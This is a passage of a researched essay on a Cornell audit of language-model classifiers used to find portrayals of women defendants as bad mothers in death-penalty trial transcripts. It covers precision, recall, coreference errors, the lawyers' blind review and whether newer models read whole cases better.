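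A lawyer may also repeat an accusation to deny it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on online posts that repeated hateful or false claims to rebut them. GPT-4 mistook 20% of the rebuttals of hate speech and 23% of the rebuttals of misinformation for statements of the claim itself. It made fewer errors when the prompt explained the difference between making a claim and repeating it to rebut it.

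One of the Cornell classifiers made a similar mistake. It was meant to flag portrayals of the defendant as greedy, deceitful or evil, but it also flagged a defence lawyer telling the jury that the prosecution blamed everything on the defendant's greed and had no evidence of it. The passage does contain the accusation, and a researcher counting uses of the word "greed" might want it, but it doesn't belong in a count of attacks on the defendant.

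### Facts, evaluations and lasting traits

"She abandoned her children" may describe the same evening as "She left the children alone from six until nine", but it adds a value judgement to the facts. The Cornell lawyers rejected some of the bad-mother flags because the flagged passages were only neutral questions or statements about the crime.

Human annotators can blur the distinction between fact and evaluation too. *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (Bhardwaj, Arora and Akhtar, 2026) describes a system that summarises witness interviews under the headings of events, facts and descriptions of character. In its example interview, a witness says that a woman was kind to a delivery boy, gave him a $400 tip and offered him a drink. The tip and the drink are facts if the witness is right, but "kind" is the witness's evaluation. The annotators labelled the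 whole answer as factual, although they labelled a nearly identical exchange, about how the delivery boy behaved towards a chef, as a description of character.

The rest of the interview shows that one kind act may reveal little about a person. The delivery boy goes back to the house and finds a dead man in a bathtub, and the same woman threatens to kill the boy. The annotators' summaries mention neither the body nor the threat. Someone who read only the summaries would learn that the woman had blonde hair, wore a red blouse and was kind. The annotators did at least present her kindness as the witness's account of one visit, which is more careful than writing that she was a kind person.

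People tend to explain what others do by their personality and underrate their circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. A short passage about a mother who leaves her children alone at night seldom shows whether she is indifferent to them or works a night shift and has nobody to ask for help. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test of whether language models make the same error. The test describes a controversial act and compares the explanation a model gives when prompted to answer as the person who acted with the one it gives as an onlooker.

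Models sometimes attribute malice less often than people do. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B a story about an employee whose colleagues had given customers misleading advice. The employee either reported them or kept quiet, and the model had to complete a sentence explaining why. It mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in at most 1% of its completions, whereas people who read the same story did so in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on what the employee had done. Adding one sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised the model's figure to between 55% and 93%. With a sentence of the same length about moving an armchair instead, the figure was 7% or less.

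Some of that rise is reasonable, since a grudge is evidence of motive. But the grudge was part of the story, so there was no reason to doubt it. In a trial, the same sentence might come from a lawyer who wants the jury to believe it. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would then give it less weight.

### How the Cornell classifier worked

The Cornell classifier learned from passages that human readers had marked as portraying the defendant as a bad mother, then scored new passages without working through these matters one at a time. A high score was a prediction that such a reader would also mark the passage, not a judgement of the defendant.

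The researchers started with scanned transcripts of eight trials, which averaged 351,000 words each. They converted the scans to text, lowercased it, removed numerals, split it into sentences and discarded those with fewer than three words. These steps are routine, but they can remove meaning. A witness's "No" would normally disappear, while the question it answered would stay. If the court reporter had typed children's ages in figures, a child of 2 and a child of 12 would look the same in the processed text.

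The researchers did the scoring with LEGAL-BERT, an older type of language model that learns by filling in missing words. In *LEGAL-BERT*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2020) describe training the model on about 12 gigabytes of legislation, court cases and contracts. The American court cases came from a library of published decisions, so the training text included a great deal of judges' prose but probably little cross-examination. The model has 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by current standards. It can read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so it could not take in a whole transcript.

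The Cornell team then trained LEGAL-BERT further on the passages that its own readers had marked. It made a separate classifier for each of four themes: the defendant's emotions, her sexuality, her supposed greed or deceit, and her mothering. To test each classifier on a new case, the team trained it on seven of the eight trials and applied it to the remaining one, repeating this until each trial had been left out once.

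A single sentence often means little without its neighbours. "Where were the children?" may be an idle question or a damning one, depending on what the witness says next. The researchers therefore cut each transcript into overlapping windows of ten sentences (1 to 10, 2 to 11, and so on). In training, a window counted as a positive example if a reader had marked at least one sentence in it. The trained classifier gave each window a score between 0 and 1. The researchers then scored each sentence by averaging the scores of the windows that contained it, of which there were ten except near the ends of a transcript.

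They joined consecutive sentences into a passage if each scored above 0.5. They kept a passage only if at least one of its sentences both scored above 0.9 and appeared to mention the defendant.

### When "she" is another woman

To find mentions of the defendant, the team used LingMess (Otmazgin, Cattan and Goldberg, 2022), a model for coreference resolution, which means grouping the words in a text that refer to the same person, such as "Jane", "the defendant" and "she". LingMess sorts pairs of expressions into six types and scores each type separately, because different types require different information.

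The researchers ran LingMess on each sentence that scored above 0.9, along with the 19 sentences before it, to group the words that referred to the same person. They counted the sentence as being about the defendant if it referred to anyone whose group included a direct mention of her or contained only "she" and "her". The second criterion in effect assumed that an unidentified woman was the defendant.

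This default is sensible because witnesses may talk about a defendant for pages without repeating her name, and a filter that required the name would discard much of their testimony. But these trials involve other women, including the defendant's mother, her daughters and social workers. Suppose the defendant's sister testifies in the penalty phase about their mother, names her once, and says thirty sentences later, "She would go out and leave us with nothing to eat." The mother's name is now out of range, so the group contains only "she" and the filter treats the sentence as one about the defendant.

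The rule can also miss real accusations. A prosecutor who cross-examines the defendant will call her "you". If her name has not come up in the previous 19 sentences, the filter may discard a direct accusation that she neglected her children.

LingMess also makes mistakes. Otmazgin, Cattan and Goldberg (2022) report in *F-coref* that it scores 81.4 out of 100 on a standard collection of texts. On a separate test of ambiguous pronouns, it scores 91.3 for masculine pronouns and 87.8 for feminine ones. The difference is small but unwelcome, because all eight defendants are women. Neither test uses trial testimony.

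Even a perfect tool of this kind would not solve the attribution problem. The passage about the abusive parents mentions the defendant repeatedly, so the filter did not remove it. Coreference resolution can establish that "she" is the defendant, but not whether she neglected someone or was neglected.

### One damning sentence and its neighbours

Averaging over windows can give a sentence a high score just because it is near a damning one. If a classifier gives a window a score of 1 when it contains one particular damning sentence and 0 when it doesn't, all ten windows that include that sentence score 1, so the sentence averages 1. The sentence immediately after it shares nine of those ten windows and averages 0.9. The average falls by 0.1 with each further sentence, and the same happens in the sentences before it. Since a sentence must score above 0.5 to be included, four sentences on each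 side qualify, and one damning sentence produces a passage of nine.

This does little harm if a lawyer reads the passage and picks out the sentence that matters. It would do more harm if someone counted flagged sentences to measure how often prosecutors attacked the defendant, because the count could be nine times too high.

The 0.9 threshold gives some protection. A sentence right next to the damning one averages exactly 0.9, which is not above the threshold, so in this idealised case only the damning sentence goes on to the name-matching step. The protection fails when two damning sentences have nine or fewer harmless sentences between them. Every ten-sentence window that includes one of those harmless sentences then includes at least one damning sentence, so the harmless sentences all average 1 and also go on to the name-matching step.

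Suppose a defence witness says, "Their mother beat the little ones. Jane was eight at the time. Some nights nobody fed them." If the classifier scores the sentences about the beating and the hunger as 1, the sentence about Jane's age also scores 1. That sentence names Jane, the defendant, so the researchers' rule keeps the whole passage as one about her. Real scores are not all 0 or 1, and the effect will usually be less tidy, but the abusive-parents passage may well have been kept in a similar way.

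### Rare sentences and false alarms

The Cornell readers marked, on average, about 0.064% of a trial's sentences as portraying the defendant as a bad mother, or 16 sentences in a transcript of 25,000. When such sentences are this rare, a classifier can seldom make a mistake and still be wrong about most of the sentences it flags.

Researchers measure this with precision, the share of flagged passages that are correct, and recall, the share of correct passages that the classifier flags. The same definitions work for single sentences. Suppose a classifier has 90% recall on the 16 true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other 24,984 sentences. It will find about 14 true cases and wrongly flag about 250 sentences, so its precision will be only about 5%.

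The same classifier would label about 99% of the transcript's sentences correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. But a program that never flagged anything would be more than 99.9% accurate. For half the flags to be correct with no loss of recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.06%, or six sentences in every 10,000.

Precision also varies from trial to trial. The Cornell readers marked 59 sentences in one of the eight trials and none in another. With the same recall and false alarm rate, precision would be about 18% in a transcript of 25,000 sentences with 59 true cases. In a transcript with no true cases, every flag would be wrong. The Cornell classifier's measured precision for this theme averaged about 6% on whole passages.

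The classifier's training probably added to the false alarms. Windows without a marked sentence vastly outnumbered windows with one, and a classifier trained on such a mixture can score well by flagging nothing. To prevent this, the researchers used a common remedy and kept only three negative windows for each positive one. As a result, a quarter of the training windows were positive, compared with far fewer than one in a hundred in a real transcript.

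In the training mixture, the odds that a window was positive were 1 to 3. A score of 0.5 means even odds, so the text of a window with that score must have tripled the starting odds. In a transcript of 25,000 sentences, 16 marked sentences can fall into at most 160 windows, so the starting odds are about 1 to 155. Tripling those gives the window about a 2% chance of being positive. A window that scored 0.9 would have about a 15% chance. These rough figures assume that the scores were accurate for the training mixture, which they may not have been. Still, nobody should take a score of 0.9 to mean 90% confidence that the passage portrays the defendant as a bad mother, let alone that she was one.

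Low precision may be acceptable for the researchers' purpose, since a lawyer looking for biased language would much rather check 264 sentences than read 25,000. But if someone treated the output as a list of the defendant's failings as a mother, about 19 of every 20 entries would be sentences that don't accuse her of any.

### GPT-3.5 and the lift to school

Wen-Yi and colleagues also put questions to general-purpose models without giving them any worked examples, and report the results in an appendix. They used GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5, which both date from 2022 and are far less capable than the models available at the end of 2026. The tests still illustrate how a reading can go wrong, but they do not show how often a current model would make the same mistake.

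The researchers did not want to give real transcripts to GPT-3.5, OpenAI's closed-source model, because of privacy concerns, so they paraphrased conversations from the trials and called the defendant Jane. Each prompt contained a one-sentence summary of the case and a short snippet. The model had to identify whether the snippet was about parenting and, if so, whether the parent was the defendant or someone else.

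In one snippet, the speaker remembers dropping Jane off at school and coming back to find her "quite intimate with her high school sweetheart". GPT-3.5 classified this as parenting by someone other than the defendant, with the explanation that taking Jane to school indicated a parent or guardian. In the real case, the speaker was Jane's partner, and a prosecutor could use the story as evidence of infidelity. GPT-3.5's classification turns it into an anecdote about a teenager and a watchful parent.

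Many people would have made the same guess from so little text. The guess became an error because GPT-3.5 presented it as an answer. The prompt contributed by not mentioning that the snippet might be too short to settle the matter. Other prompts in the appendix offered the option "need additional information".

### A colleague or a daughter

Two of those prompts used the same snippet, in which a speaker says that when Jane was home alone with the children, she didn't care about them and just played on her computer all day. Jane was on trial for murdering a colleague in one prompt and her daughter in the other. The researchers asked whether the parenting was related to the facts of the crime. GPT-3.5's answer was "need additional information" in the colleague case and "likely", with high confidence, in the daughter case. The researchers marked both answers as correct.

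There is a good argument that they were relevant, because the legal test for relevance is easy to pass. Tennessee's advisory commission called the state's version "a lenient one" in its comments on *Rule 401* of the Tennessee Rules of Evidence. As in the earlier example of the neighbour's testimony, neglect can help to explain a child's death, but it hardly bears on a colleague's murder except through a character inference. A model that gave the same answer for both victims would overlook that difference.

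The prompt about the daughter did not say how she died, how old she was, or whether she was one of the children at home. In another case in the same appendix, the victim was a 21-year-old woman whose mother had hired a man to shoot her. If Jane's daughter died like that, the hours Jane spent on her computer would be as irrelevant as they were to the colleague's murder. "Need additional information" was therefore the better answer for both victims. GPT-3.5 was right to treat the daughter's case differently, but the prompt gave no evidence to justify its high confidence, only the charge.

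People let moral disapproval affect their view of the facts in a similar way. In *No Child Left Alone*, participants read about mothers who had left a child alone and estimated how much danger the child was in. Their estimates closely followed how wrong they thought the mother had been, according to UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016), even though her reason for leaving made no difference to the danger. The effect grew when participants could express their disapproval separately, although the researchers had expected it to shrink. Asking a model to judge the defendant's parenting before it reports what happened might have a similar effect, though the Cornell tests do not address this.

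Two prompts are too few to tell whether GPT-3.5 was judging relevance or letting the accusation bias its reading of the evidence. A better test would keep the daughter as the victim and vary the cause of death. If a model answered "likely" when she starved but not when a hired gunman shot her, it would be responding to relevance, whereas if it answered "likely" both times, the charge itself would be determining the answer. The researchers could also ask how serious the neglect was, since who was murdered shouldn't change what Jane did on an ordinary afternoon. They would need to run each prompt many times, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

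### FLAN-T5 and an attack on a mother

FLAN-T5-large is a small open-source model that met the team's privacy requirements, so the researchers could give it real excerpts from the case of the 21-year-old, with the names changed. "Sophia" was the mother, "Nancy" the daughter and "Jack" the family friend who shot Nancy. The prosecutor told the jury that the woman who had carried Nancy in her womb for nine months and listened to her heartbeat had her finger on the trigger, just as Jack did.

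When the researchers asked who "the woman" was, FLAN-T5 correctly answered "Sophia". They also asked whether the sentence described the defendant as a bad parent, and told the model to explain its answer. It answered "no" without an explanation.

The prosecutor mentioned a womb and a heartbeat to present the crime as a betrayal of motherhood. Neither was needed to state the charge, which was that Sophia hired a killer, so the "no" can't be justified by saying the prosecutor was only restating it. The sentence contains no word like "bad" or "neglectful", which may be why FLAN-T5 missed the attack even though it could identify the target.

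FLAN-T5's answers also depended on small changes to the prompt. The researchers asked whether the sentence "Nancy is dead" mentioned the defendant, and if so, who that was. The model answered "yes" but gave no name. The case summary in that prompt said Sophia had been convicted but did not call her the defendant. After the researchers added a sentence identifying her as the defendant, the model correctly answered "no".

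## What did the audit of eight capital trials find?

The Cornell audit mainly concerned the LEGAL-BERT classifiers, and the tests of GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5 were a small part of it. Judged by the standard of the people who first read the transcripts, the bad-mother classifier was wrong about most of the passages it flagged and missed most of the sentences it should have found. When three experienced lawyers reviewed a sample of disputed passages, they disagreed with one another on about a fifth of them.

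### Three hundred hours of reading

Wen-Yi and colleagues obtained the trial transcripts of all 47 cisgender women who were on death row in January 2024. Transcripts are public, but one can cost thousands of dollars, and the team relied on personal contacts with defence lawyers for copies. It used only the eight transcripts whose scans had converted most cleanly to text. These ran from 1,126 to 3,415 pages.

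That choice probably makes the classifiers look better than they are. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025), a later article that shares two authors with the audit, describes how conversion can mix line numbers into the text, or split a prosecutor's remark in two and attribute part of it to someone else. Such errors would be more common in the other 39 transcripts.

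Two lawyers who had worked closely on capital trials drew up a provisional list of themes and used it to train graduate assistants with legal backgrounds. The assistants read the eight transcripts in full, including both phases of each trial, and marked every passage that fitted one of the four themes. This took more than 300 hours. At that rate, all 47 transcripts would take more than 1,700 hours, so the team wanted a classifier.

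The assistants met weekly to discuss difficult cases, but only one assistant read each transcript, so nobody knows how often two readers would have agreed. Some assistants marked single sentences, while others marked whole exchanges, including short answers that mean nothing alone.

The assistants marked 148 sentences as describing the defendant as a bad mother, the fewest for any theme. Fifty-nine of them came from one trial, which the researchers call trial H to protect the defendant's identity. The assistants marked how speakers portrayed the defendants, not whether the portrayals were true.

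### Scores for the four themes

The researchers held out each trial in turn and counted a passage flagged by the bad-mother classifier as correct if the assistant had marked at least one sentence in it. By that fairly generous standard, the classifier's precision averaged 0.063, so about one flagged passage in 16 was correct. Its recall averaged 0.246, so in a typical trial it missed about three quarters of the sentences the assistant had marked.

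| Theme | Sentences marked | Precision, all flagged passages | Precision, top three per trial | Recall, sentences | Disputed passages where lawyers agreed with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 255 | 15.1% | 41.7% | 48.4% | 16 of 28 |
| Sexuality | 339 | 12.6% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 3 of 30 |
| Greed or deceit | 793 | 27.2% | 45.8% | 28.7% | 14 of 32 |
| Bad mother | 148 | 6.3% | 8.3% | 24.6% | 3 of 26 |

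Reading only the highest-scoring passages to save time would have helped a good deal for the other three themes, but hardly at all for bad mother. The published average covers the top three passages from each of the eight trials, 24 in all, and only two of them were right. Both came from trial H, which had by far the most marked sentences. In trials D and E, the classifier also flagged some passages that the assistants had marked, but none of these was among its top three.

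The researchers give no overall precision for trials B and C, most likely because the classifier flagged nothing in either. The later review fits this explanation, since the lawyers were due to see three disputed flags from each trial and saw 18, enough for six trials. Flagging nothing was right for trial C, where the assistant had marked nothing, but the assistant had marked 21 sentences in trial B. If the classifier did flag nothing in both trials, there were only 18 top passages, and two correct out of 18 is still only 11%.

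A shortage of examples must explain part of the bad-mother classifier's poor result. When the researchers tested it on trial H, it had only 89 marked sentences from the other trials to learn from. But the emotions classifier had the best recall of the four with only 255, and the sexuality classifier, with 339, did about as badly as the bad-mother classifier in the lawyers' review.

Vocabulary probably matters too. The lawyers often pointed to particular words when explaining their decisions, such as "calm", "upset" and "remorse" for emotions, and "greedy" and "manipulative" for greed and deceit. But a lawyer can attack a woman as a mother without using any such word, by mentioning where her children live now, and a classifier that has seen few examples is unlikely to learn this.

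### The lawyers' blind review

The assistants' marks could be wrong, so the team asked three of its members, all lawyers who had represented defendants in capital trials, to review passages on which an assistant and a classifier disagreed. For each theme, a researcher took the passages the assistant had left unmarked and chose those the classifier had scored highest, up to three per trial. The researcher also chose six to eight marked passages that the classifier had scored lowest.

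The lawyers knew that the assistant and the classifier disagreed about every passage, but not which one had flagged it. They discussed each passage and decided together whether at least one sentence in it fitted the theme. If they could not agree, they recorded it as undecided.

The lawyers reviewed 26 bad-mother passages in 42 minutes. Of the 18 that only the classifier had flagged, they upheld two, rejected 12 and were undecided on four. Of the eight that only the assistants had marked, they upheld six, rejected one and were undecided on one. They therefore agreed with the classifier on three passages, or 11.5%, and with the assistants on 18.

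The 11.5% figure is the classifier's accuracy on disputed passages, not its overall accuracy. Suppose two people sort the same 1,000 passages and disagree on 26, and a referee who reviews only those 26 agrees with the second person on three. If both people were right about the other 974, the second person was right about 977 of the 1,000. The Cornell lawyers saw none of the many pages that both the assistant and the classifier had passed over, and the disputed passages they saw were extreme cases.

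Wen-Yi and colleagues also count the undecided passages as ones where the lawyers did not agree with the classifier, which lowers the figure. Without those passages, the figure would be three out of 21, or 14%.

The review helps in interpreting the precision scores. On emotions, the lawyers upheld 16 of the 22 passages that only the classifier had flagged, so many of its apparent errors were passages the assistants had missed. For example, the assistants had often overlooked descriptions of a defendant who showed no remorse. On bad mother, most of the 18 disputed flags the lawyers reviewed were real errors. If they had reviewed all the classifier's disputed flags for bad mother and upheld the same share, its precision would rise from about 6% to about 17%. That estimate is probably too high, because the lawyers saw the flags with the highest scores.

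### Why the lawyers rejected the flags

The researchers recorded one main reason for each of the 16 flagged passages that the lawyers did not uphold. Seven had nothing to do with the theme. Four were about parenting but did not describe the defendant, like the account of her violent parents discussed earlier. Four were neutral questions or statements of fact about the case. In the remaining passage, the defence was answering an accusation.

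None of the 16 bad-mother passages failed mainly because the lawyers needed a longer extract, but for the sexuality theme they gave missing context as the main reason for three passages and a secondary reason for five more. The bad-mother passages averaged about 18 sentences, against 13 for the other themes, which may have made them easier to judge. But the lawyers' reasons also suggest that most of the classifier's mistakes on the bad-mother theme could be seen in the extracts themselves, and that more text would not have been enough to prevent them.

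### A plot, a complaint and a new baby

The lawyers disagreed with one another mainly in trials where the victim was the defendant's own child. In one passage, the speaker told jurors that "this woman" had been trying for months to get a man to kill her daughter, and that the man had complained to the girl's father that she would not leave him alone about it. Some of the lawyers considered this simply a statement of the facts, and the group recorded the passage as undecided.

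Their difficulty is understandable. If the allegation is true, those conversations are the crime, and a prosecutor could hardly present the case without them. A listener will certainly conclude that the defendant was a terrible mother without the speaker having to say so. The phrase "this woman" may have sounded contemptuous in court, but a transcript doesn't record tone of voice.

The published accounts conflict over whether the assistant or the classifier flagged this passage. Wen-Yi and colleagues write in the main text that the assistant flagged it and the classifier did not, but they report the opposite in an appendix table. The conference version has the same main text but omits the table, and the totals are consistent with either account. Depending on which account is right, either the classifier or the assistant treated a description of the crime as an attack on the defendant's mothering.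 In either case, the three lawyers could not settle the question.

One passage concerned a defendant who had said that her daughter was ruining her life. The speaker, evidently a prosecutor, told jurors that there had "never been a truer statement", and that the crime was about the defendant and not about her daughter. All three lawyers thought this implied that a mother should care about her daughter more than herself, but the classifier had missed the passage.

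The defendant's remark was useful evidence of motive, and the prosecutor could have quoted it for that purpose alone. The criticism comes from what the prosecutor added, a complaint that the killing was about the defendant and not about the victim. That complaint would be strange if the victim had been a business partner, because nobody expects people to put their business partners first. It makes sense only if the listener already has a standard for mothers in mind, though a prosecutor might hold a father to the same standard.

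A value judgement can depend on very few words. While reviewing the sexuality theme, the lawyers read a passage, which the classifier had not flagged, about a woman who had moved into her mother's crowded house. The speaker said that "she now goes and has another baby". The lawyers heard a judgement in that sentence but not in "She has another baby". Both sentences report the same birth, so checking the speaker's facts would not reveal the difference.

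### Facts that accuse

Another speaker made the accusation using only facts. Jurors heard that the defendant had been in prison for selling drugs, that her son had been in prison for years, that one daughter was serving five years and that the other was living with her grandmother. The speaker then said they hoped there might be some hope for that daughter. The assistant marked the passage and the classifier did not. The lawyers agreed with the assistant, since the passage implied that the children had turned out badly because their mother was unfit.

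All four facts in that list may be true, but a mother's neglect is only one possible explanation for them, as with Kerry Dalton's children. A summary that accurately repeated them in the same order would also repeat the insinuation of neglect.

The lawyers were undecided about a passage in which the defendant ordered her son, "just a young man", to kill his uncle. They recorded that they hesitated because the passage stated the facts of the crime. The order was also an abuse of her authority as a mother, and the description of her son invites pity for him and blame for her.

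### A plea for her life

One of the two flags the lawyers upheld came from what was almost certainly a defence speech. The speaker argued that the defendant would be no danger to children if she went to prison for life, and said she had dreamed of being a mother but nobody had given her the tools to do it properly. Child protective services removed her four children the day the victim died, from a home the speaker called "disgusting and unsafe".

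The lawyers decided that the description of the home portrayed her as an unfit mother. The label was correct, since one such sentence was enough. But the speaker was trying to save her life, and mentioned the home while explaining why she deserved mercy. A count of prosecutors' attacks on mothers based on the classifier's output would wrongly include this passage, even though both the classifier and the lawyers had labelled it correctly.

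The lawyers excluded the defence speech about greed, described earlier, because it denied the accusation. In the plea for life, the defence accepted the criticism and tried to explain it. To tell these speeches apart, a reader has to know both who is speaking and whether the speaker accepts the criticism.

Fact and opinion are also hard to separate in the words "disgusting and unsafe". Philosophers call words like these thick concepts because they seem to both describe and evaluate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. An inspector could check whether a home was unsafe by looking for exposed wiring or rotten food. "Disgusting" also describes the home, but it conveys the speaker's revulsion as well. If the record supported it, replacing the phrase with "there was rotten food in the kitchen" would remove the revulsion.

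### If a mother kills her child, is "bad mother" a fact?

Some of the Cornell lawyers thought that a woman who kills her children is by definition a bad mother. They added that lawyers may fairly discuss the facts of a crime, so a passage that only recounts the killing should not count as gender bias.

There is a respectable philosophical case for treating "bad mother" as a fact. In *Good and Evil*, reprinted in 1967, the philosopher Peter Geach argued that the standard for "good" or "bad" depends on the noun that follows. A big flea is not a big animal, and similarly, learning separately that something is good and that it is a car does not show that it is a good car. One also has to know what cars are for. Geach thought that such judgements could be plain descriptions. Someone who understood cricket but cared nothing for it could say accurately whether a pitch was good for batting.

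Applied to parents, the argument would be that anyone who understands what a mother is knows that she is supposed to keep her child alive, so a woman who deliberately kills her child fails as a mother, whatever the speaker feels about her. Geach did not discuss mothers, though, and he admitted that it was much harder to work out what makes a man good from the meaning of "man" than to do the same for a tool.

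The philosopher Philippa Foot also attacked the sharp division between facts and values, but with a different argument. She argued that people cannot call just anything good or bad, because a moral judgement has to be connected with human good or harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she denied that someone could accept all the evidence for an evaluation and still be free to refuse the conclusion. On this view, it would be very odd to agree that a woman had murdered her child for money but call it a matter of taste whether she had been a bad mother.

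The contrary view is that "bad mother" remains a judgement, because being a mother involves more than any single act can settle. In *Dual character concepts and the normative dimension of conceptual representation*, Knobe, Prasada and Newman (2013) tested seven concepts, including "mother", for two separate standards of membership, one based on concrete features and the other on values. A woman who gave birth to a child might be its mother by the concrete standard, yet people might still deny that she was truly a mother to it.

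Del Pinal and Reuter (2016), in *Dual character concepts in social cognition*, argue that the value-based standard depends mainly on commitment. In their example, a man provides for all his children's needs only because he thinks it will help his political career, and many people would say he is not a true father. They contrast him with an uncle who loves the children and works hard for them but cannot always give them what they need. In their main experiments, they described people in various occupations as either very skilled or completely devoted, and concluded that devotion mattered more than skill to whether someone was, for example, a "true artist". They left out "mother" because gender affects such judgements. Their results therefore bear only indirectly on the courtroom phrase, also because a "true mother" is not simply the opposite of a bad one.

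Their distinction still helps in reading the Cornell passages. In the plea for life, the defence portrayed a woman who wanted to be a good mother and did not know how, while the speaker who quoted "ruining my life" portrayed one who did not care about her daughter. Both portrayals fit the label "bad mother", but they are nearly opposite accounts of the defendant's devotion to her children, and a juror deciding whether she should live might treat them very differently.

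The case for calling "bad mother" a fact is strongest when a woman deliberately killed her child and understood what she was doing. It is weaker if she was psychotic and believed she was protecting the child, or if another adult struck the blows and she failed to intervene. It fails completely if the conviction was mistaken, as Melissa Lucio's lawyers say hers was. Geach's own argument also gives some reason for caution, because the standard for "bad" depends on the noun it describes. Killing a child is a terrible act by a mother, but "bad mother" is a judgment of the whole person, who may have raised that child and several others for years.

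A reader looking for biased language does not have to resolve this. A speaker can state the charge without adding any view of the defendant as a mother, and the reader is looking for that addition. After reading several such passages, the Cornell lawyers created a separate category for factual descriptions of crimes in which the victim was the defendant's child. This was sensible, because an account of the killing no longer has to be classed as either an attack on the defendant's mothering or irrelevant to it.

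### How far the results can be trusted

The audit's most serious weakness is that it had no second independent reader. Koenecke and colleagues explain that legal experts often disagree about complex labels, so several people should label each example and then reconcile their differences. They add that if experts cannot agree on the criteria, the concept may need more work. That seems to be true of "bad mother". The lawyers were undecided on 19% of the passages for this theme, the highest share of the four themes, even though they could discuss each passage together.

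Inconsistent marks harm both a classifier's training and the researchers' scoring of it. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would have lost points for flagging the plea for life, because the assistant had left it unmarked.

The numbers are also small. Two of the 18 passages that only the classifier had flagged were upheld, which would be compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 33% if the passages were a random sample. They were not random, and they came from very few trials, so the real uncertainty is greater. It is safe to conclude that this classifier did badly on this theme, but the exact percentages should not be applied to other trials, let alone other models.

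All eight defendants were women sentenced to death, so the audit cannot show whether the assistants would have marked the same words about a father, or whether a classifier would have flagged them.

The reviewers' experience as defence lawyers might have made them quick to see bias, but it is a poor explanation for the classifier's low score, because they rejected 12 of its 18 flags. Their background matters more for the six passages where they upheld an assistant's mark. A former prosecutor might have read the list of imprisoned children as a fair reply to the defence. The reviewers also belonged to the team that had devised the themes and trained the assistants, which could have made them more likely than outsiders to agree with the assistants. Outsiders cannot easily check the reviewers' decisions, because the researchers released only their code and withheld the marked transcripts to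 protect the defendants' privacy.

LEGAL-BERT was a reasonable choice when the team made it. Koenecke and colleagues describe research in which a version of LEGAL-BERT trained to identify types of reasoning in Supreme Court opinions came close to human performance, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 struggled. But LEGAL-BERT's original training text resembles opinions much more than it resembles cross-examination. The audit has no comparable test of a stronger model on the same eight trials, so it cannot separate the faults of an old model from the difficulty of the task. Some of the difficulty would remain with any model, because where the experts disagreed there was no agreed correct answer to match.

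### What the lawyers found useful

The lawyers still liked working with the classifiers. One said that seeing the disagreements "helps remind me that I may have my own biases" and helped identify blind spots. Several thought the output would be good for training new assistants. After the emotions review, the team added a subcategory for remorselessness, which its assistants had been overlooking.

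The lawyers also complained that they had lost the context they needed to make decisions. They had to judge each extract as it stood, while an assistant who reads a whole transcript can change an earlier decision when a pattern emerges.

Wen-Yi and colleagues argue that a classifier can save time by filtering out irrelevant pages, so that several experts can read the passages that remain. They also report that the lawyers would rather check many irrelevant passages than miss a relevant one. That preference counts against using the classifier as a filter for the bad-mother theme, because it missed about three quarters of the marked sentences, and a lawyer who read only its output would never see them. It was more useful as a second check on transcripts that a person had already read in full, though its 18 disputed flags produced only two passages that the lawyers accepted.

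Two of the audit's lawyers, Greenfield and Babcock, later used simpler tools for their own study of sexualising evidence in 48 trials. They describe reading and coding closing arguments and the defendants' testimony, then searching all the transcripts for 20 words and word stems such as "adulter-" and "seduc-", and do not mention a trained classifier. The searches made mistakes too, such as returning "naked eye" for "naked", but anyone can easily see why and discard the result.

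## Do newer models make the same mistakes?

The Cornell scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. LEGAL-BERT could process only 512 tokens at a time, and GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5 date from 2022. According to *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), by the summer of 2025 GPT-5 could process 128,000 tokens, the open model Qwen3 about 262,000, and Google's Gemini 2.5 models a million. The eight Cornell transcripts averaged 351,000 words, or roughly 470,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro could process a trial of that length in full, but GPT-5 could process only about a quarter of it at once.

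A model that reads the whole trial does not need some of the shortcuts that caused errors at Cornell. It does not have to assume that an unidentified "she" is the defendant just because the last person named was mentioned thirty sentences earlier, and it can use the judge's rulings and the earlier testimony. Newer models are also much better at working out what a passage means, so one of them would very probably outperform LEGAL-BERT on the same transcripts. The studies below cannot show by how much, because none repeats the Cornell audit. They test models on related tasks, such as summarising hearings about parents, reading child-welfare notes, proposing custody arrangements and playing jurors. Some of the studies published in 2026 used models from 2024, so a recent paper may not have tested recent models.

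### Reading a whole case

A model may accept a long text and still overlook much of it. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 leading models on summarising legal cases whose documents often ran to more than 100,000 tokens. The models left out important information more often than they made things up. All of them did well on simple items such as the filing date but struggled with rarer, more complicated ones such as settlements, and they did worse as the cases got longer.

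In a capital trial, leaving out evidence can do as much damage as inventing it. Suppose a neighbour testifies that the defendant left her children alone at night, then admits under cross-examination that their grandmother lived in the house. A summary that includes only the first statement would mislead its reader, even if every sentence in it were accurate.

*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tested models on transcripts from child-welfare cases, including hearings on whether to end a parent's legal rights. These transcripts are full of testimony about parents. For each of 100 cases, a model received about 14 transcripts and had to write a statement of facts, the part of a legal brief that tells the court what happened. Experienced lawyers often need 20 to 40 hours or more to draft such a brief.

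Three legal experts drew up a checklist of 41 items for this task, and several would help anyone reading a capital transcript. Under these items, the statement should explain where the agency's account of the first incident differs from the parent's, what hardships the parent faced when young, which required services the parent completed, and how the agency ignored the parent or undermined their efforts. A summary that covered these points would be unlikely to reduce someone to "a bad mother".

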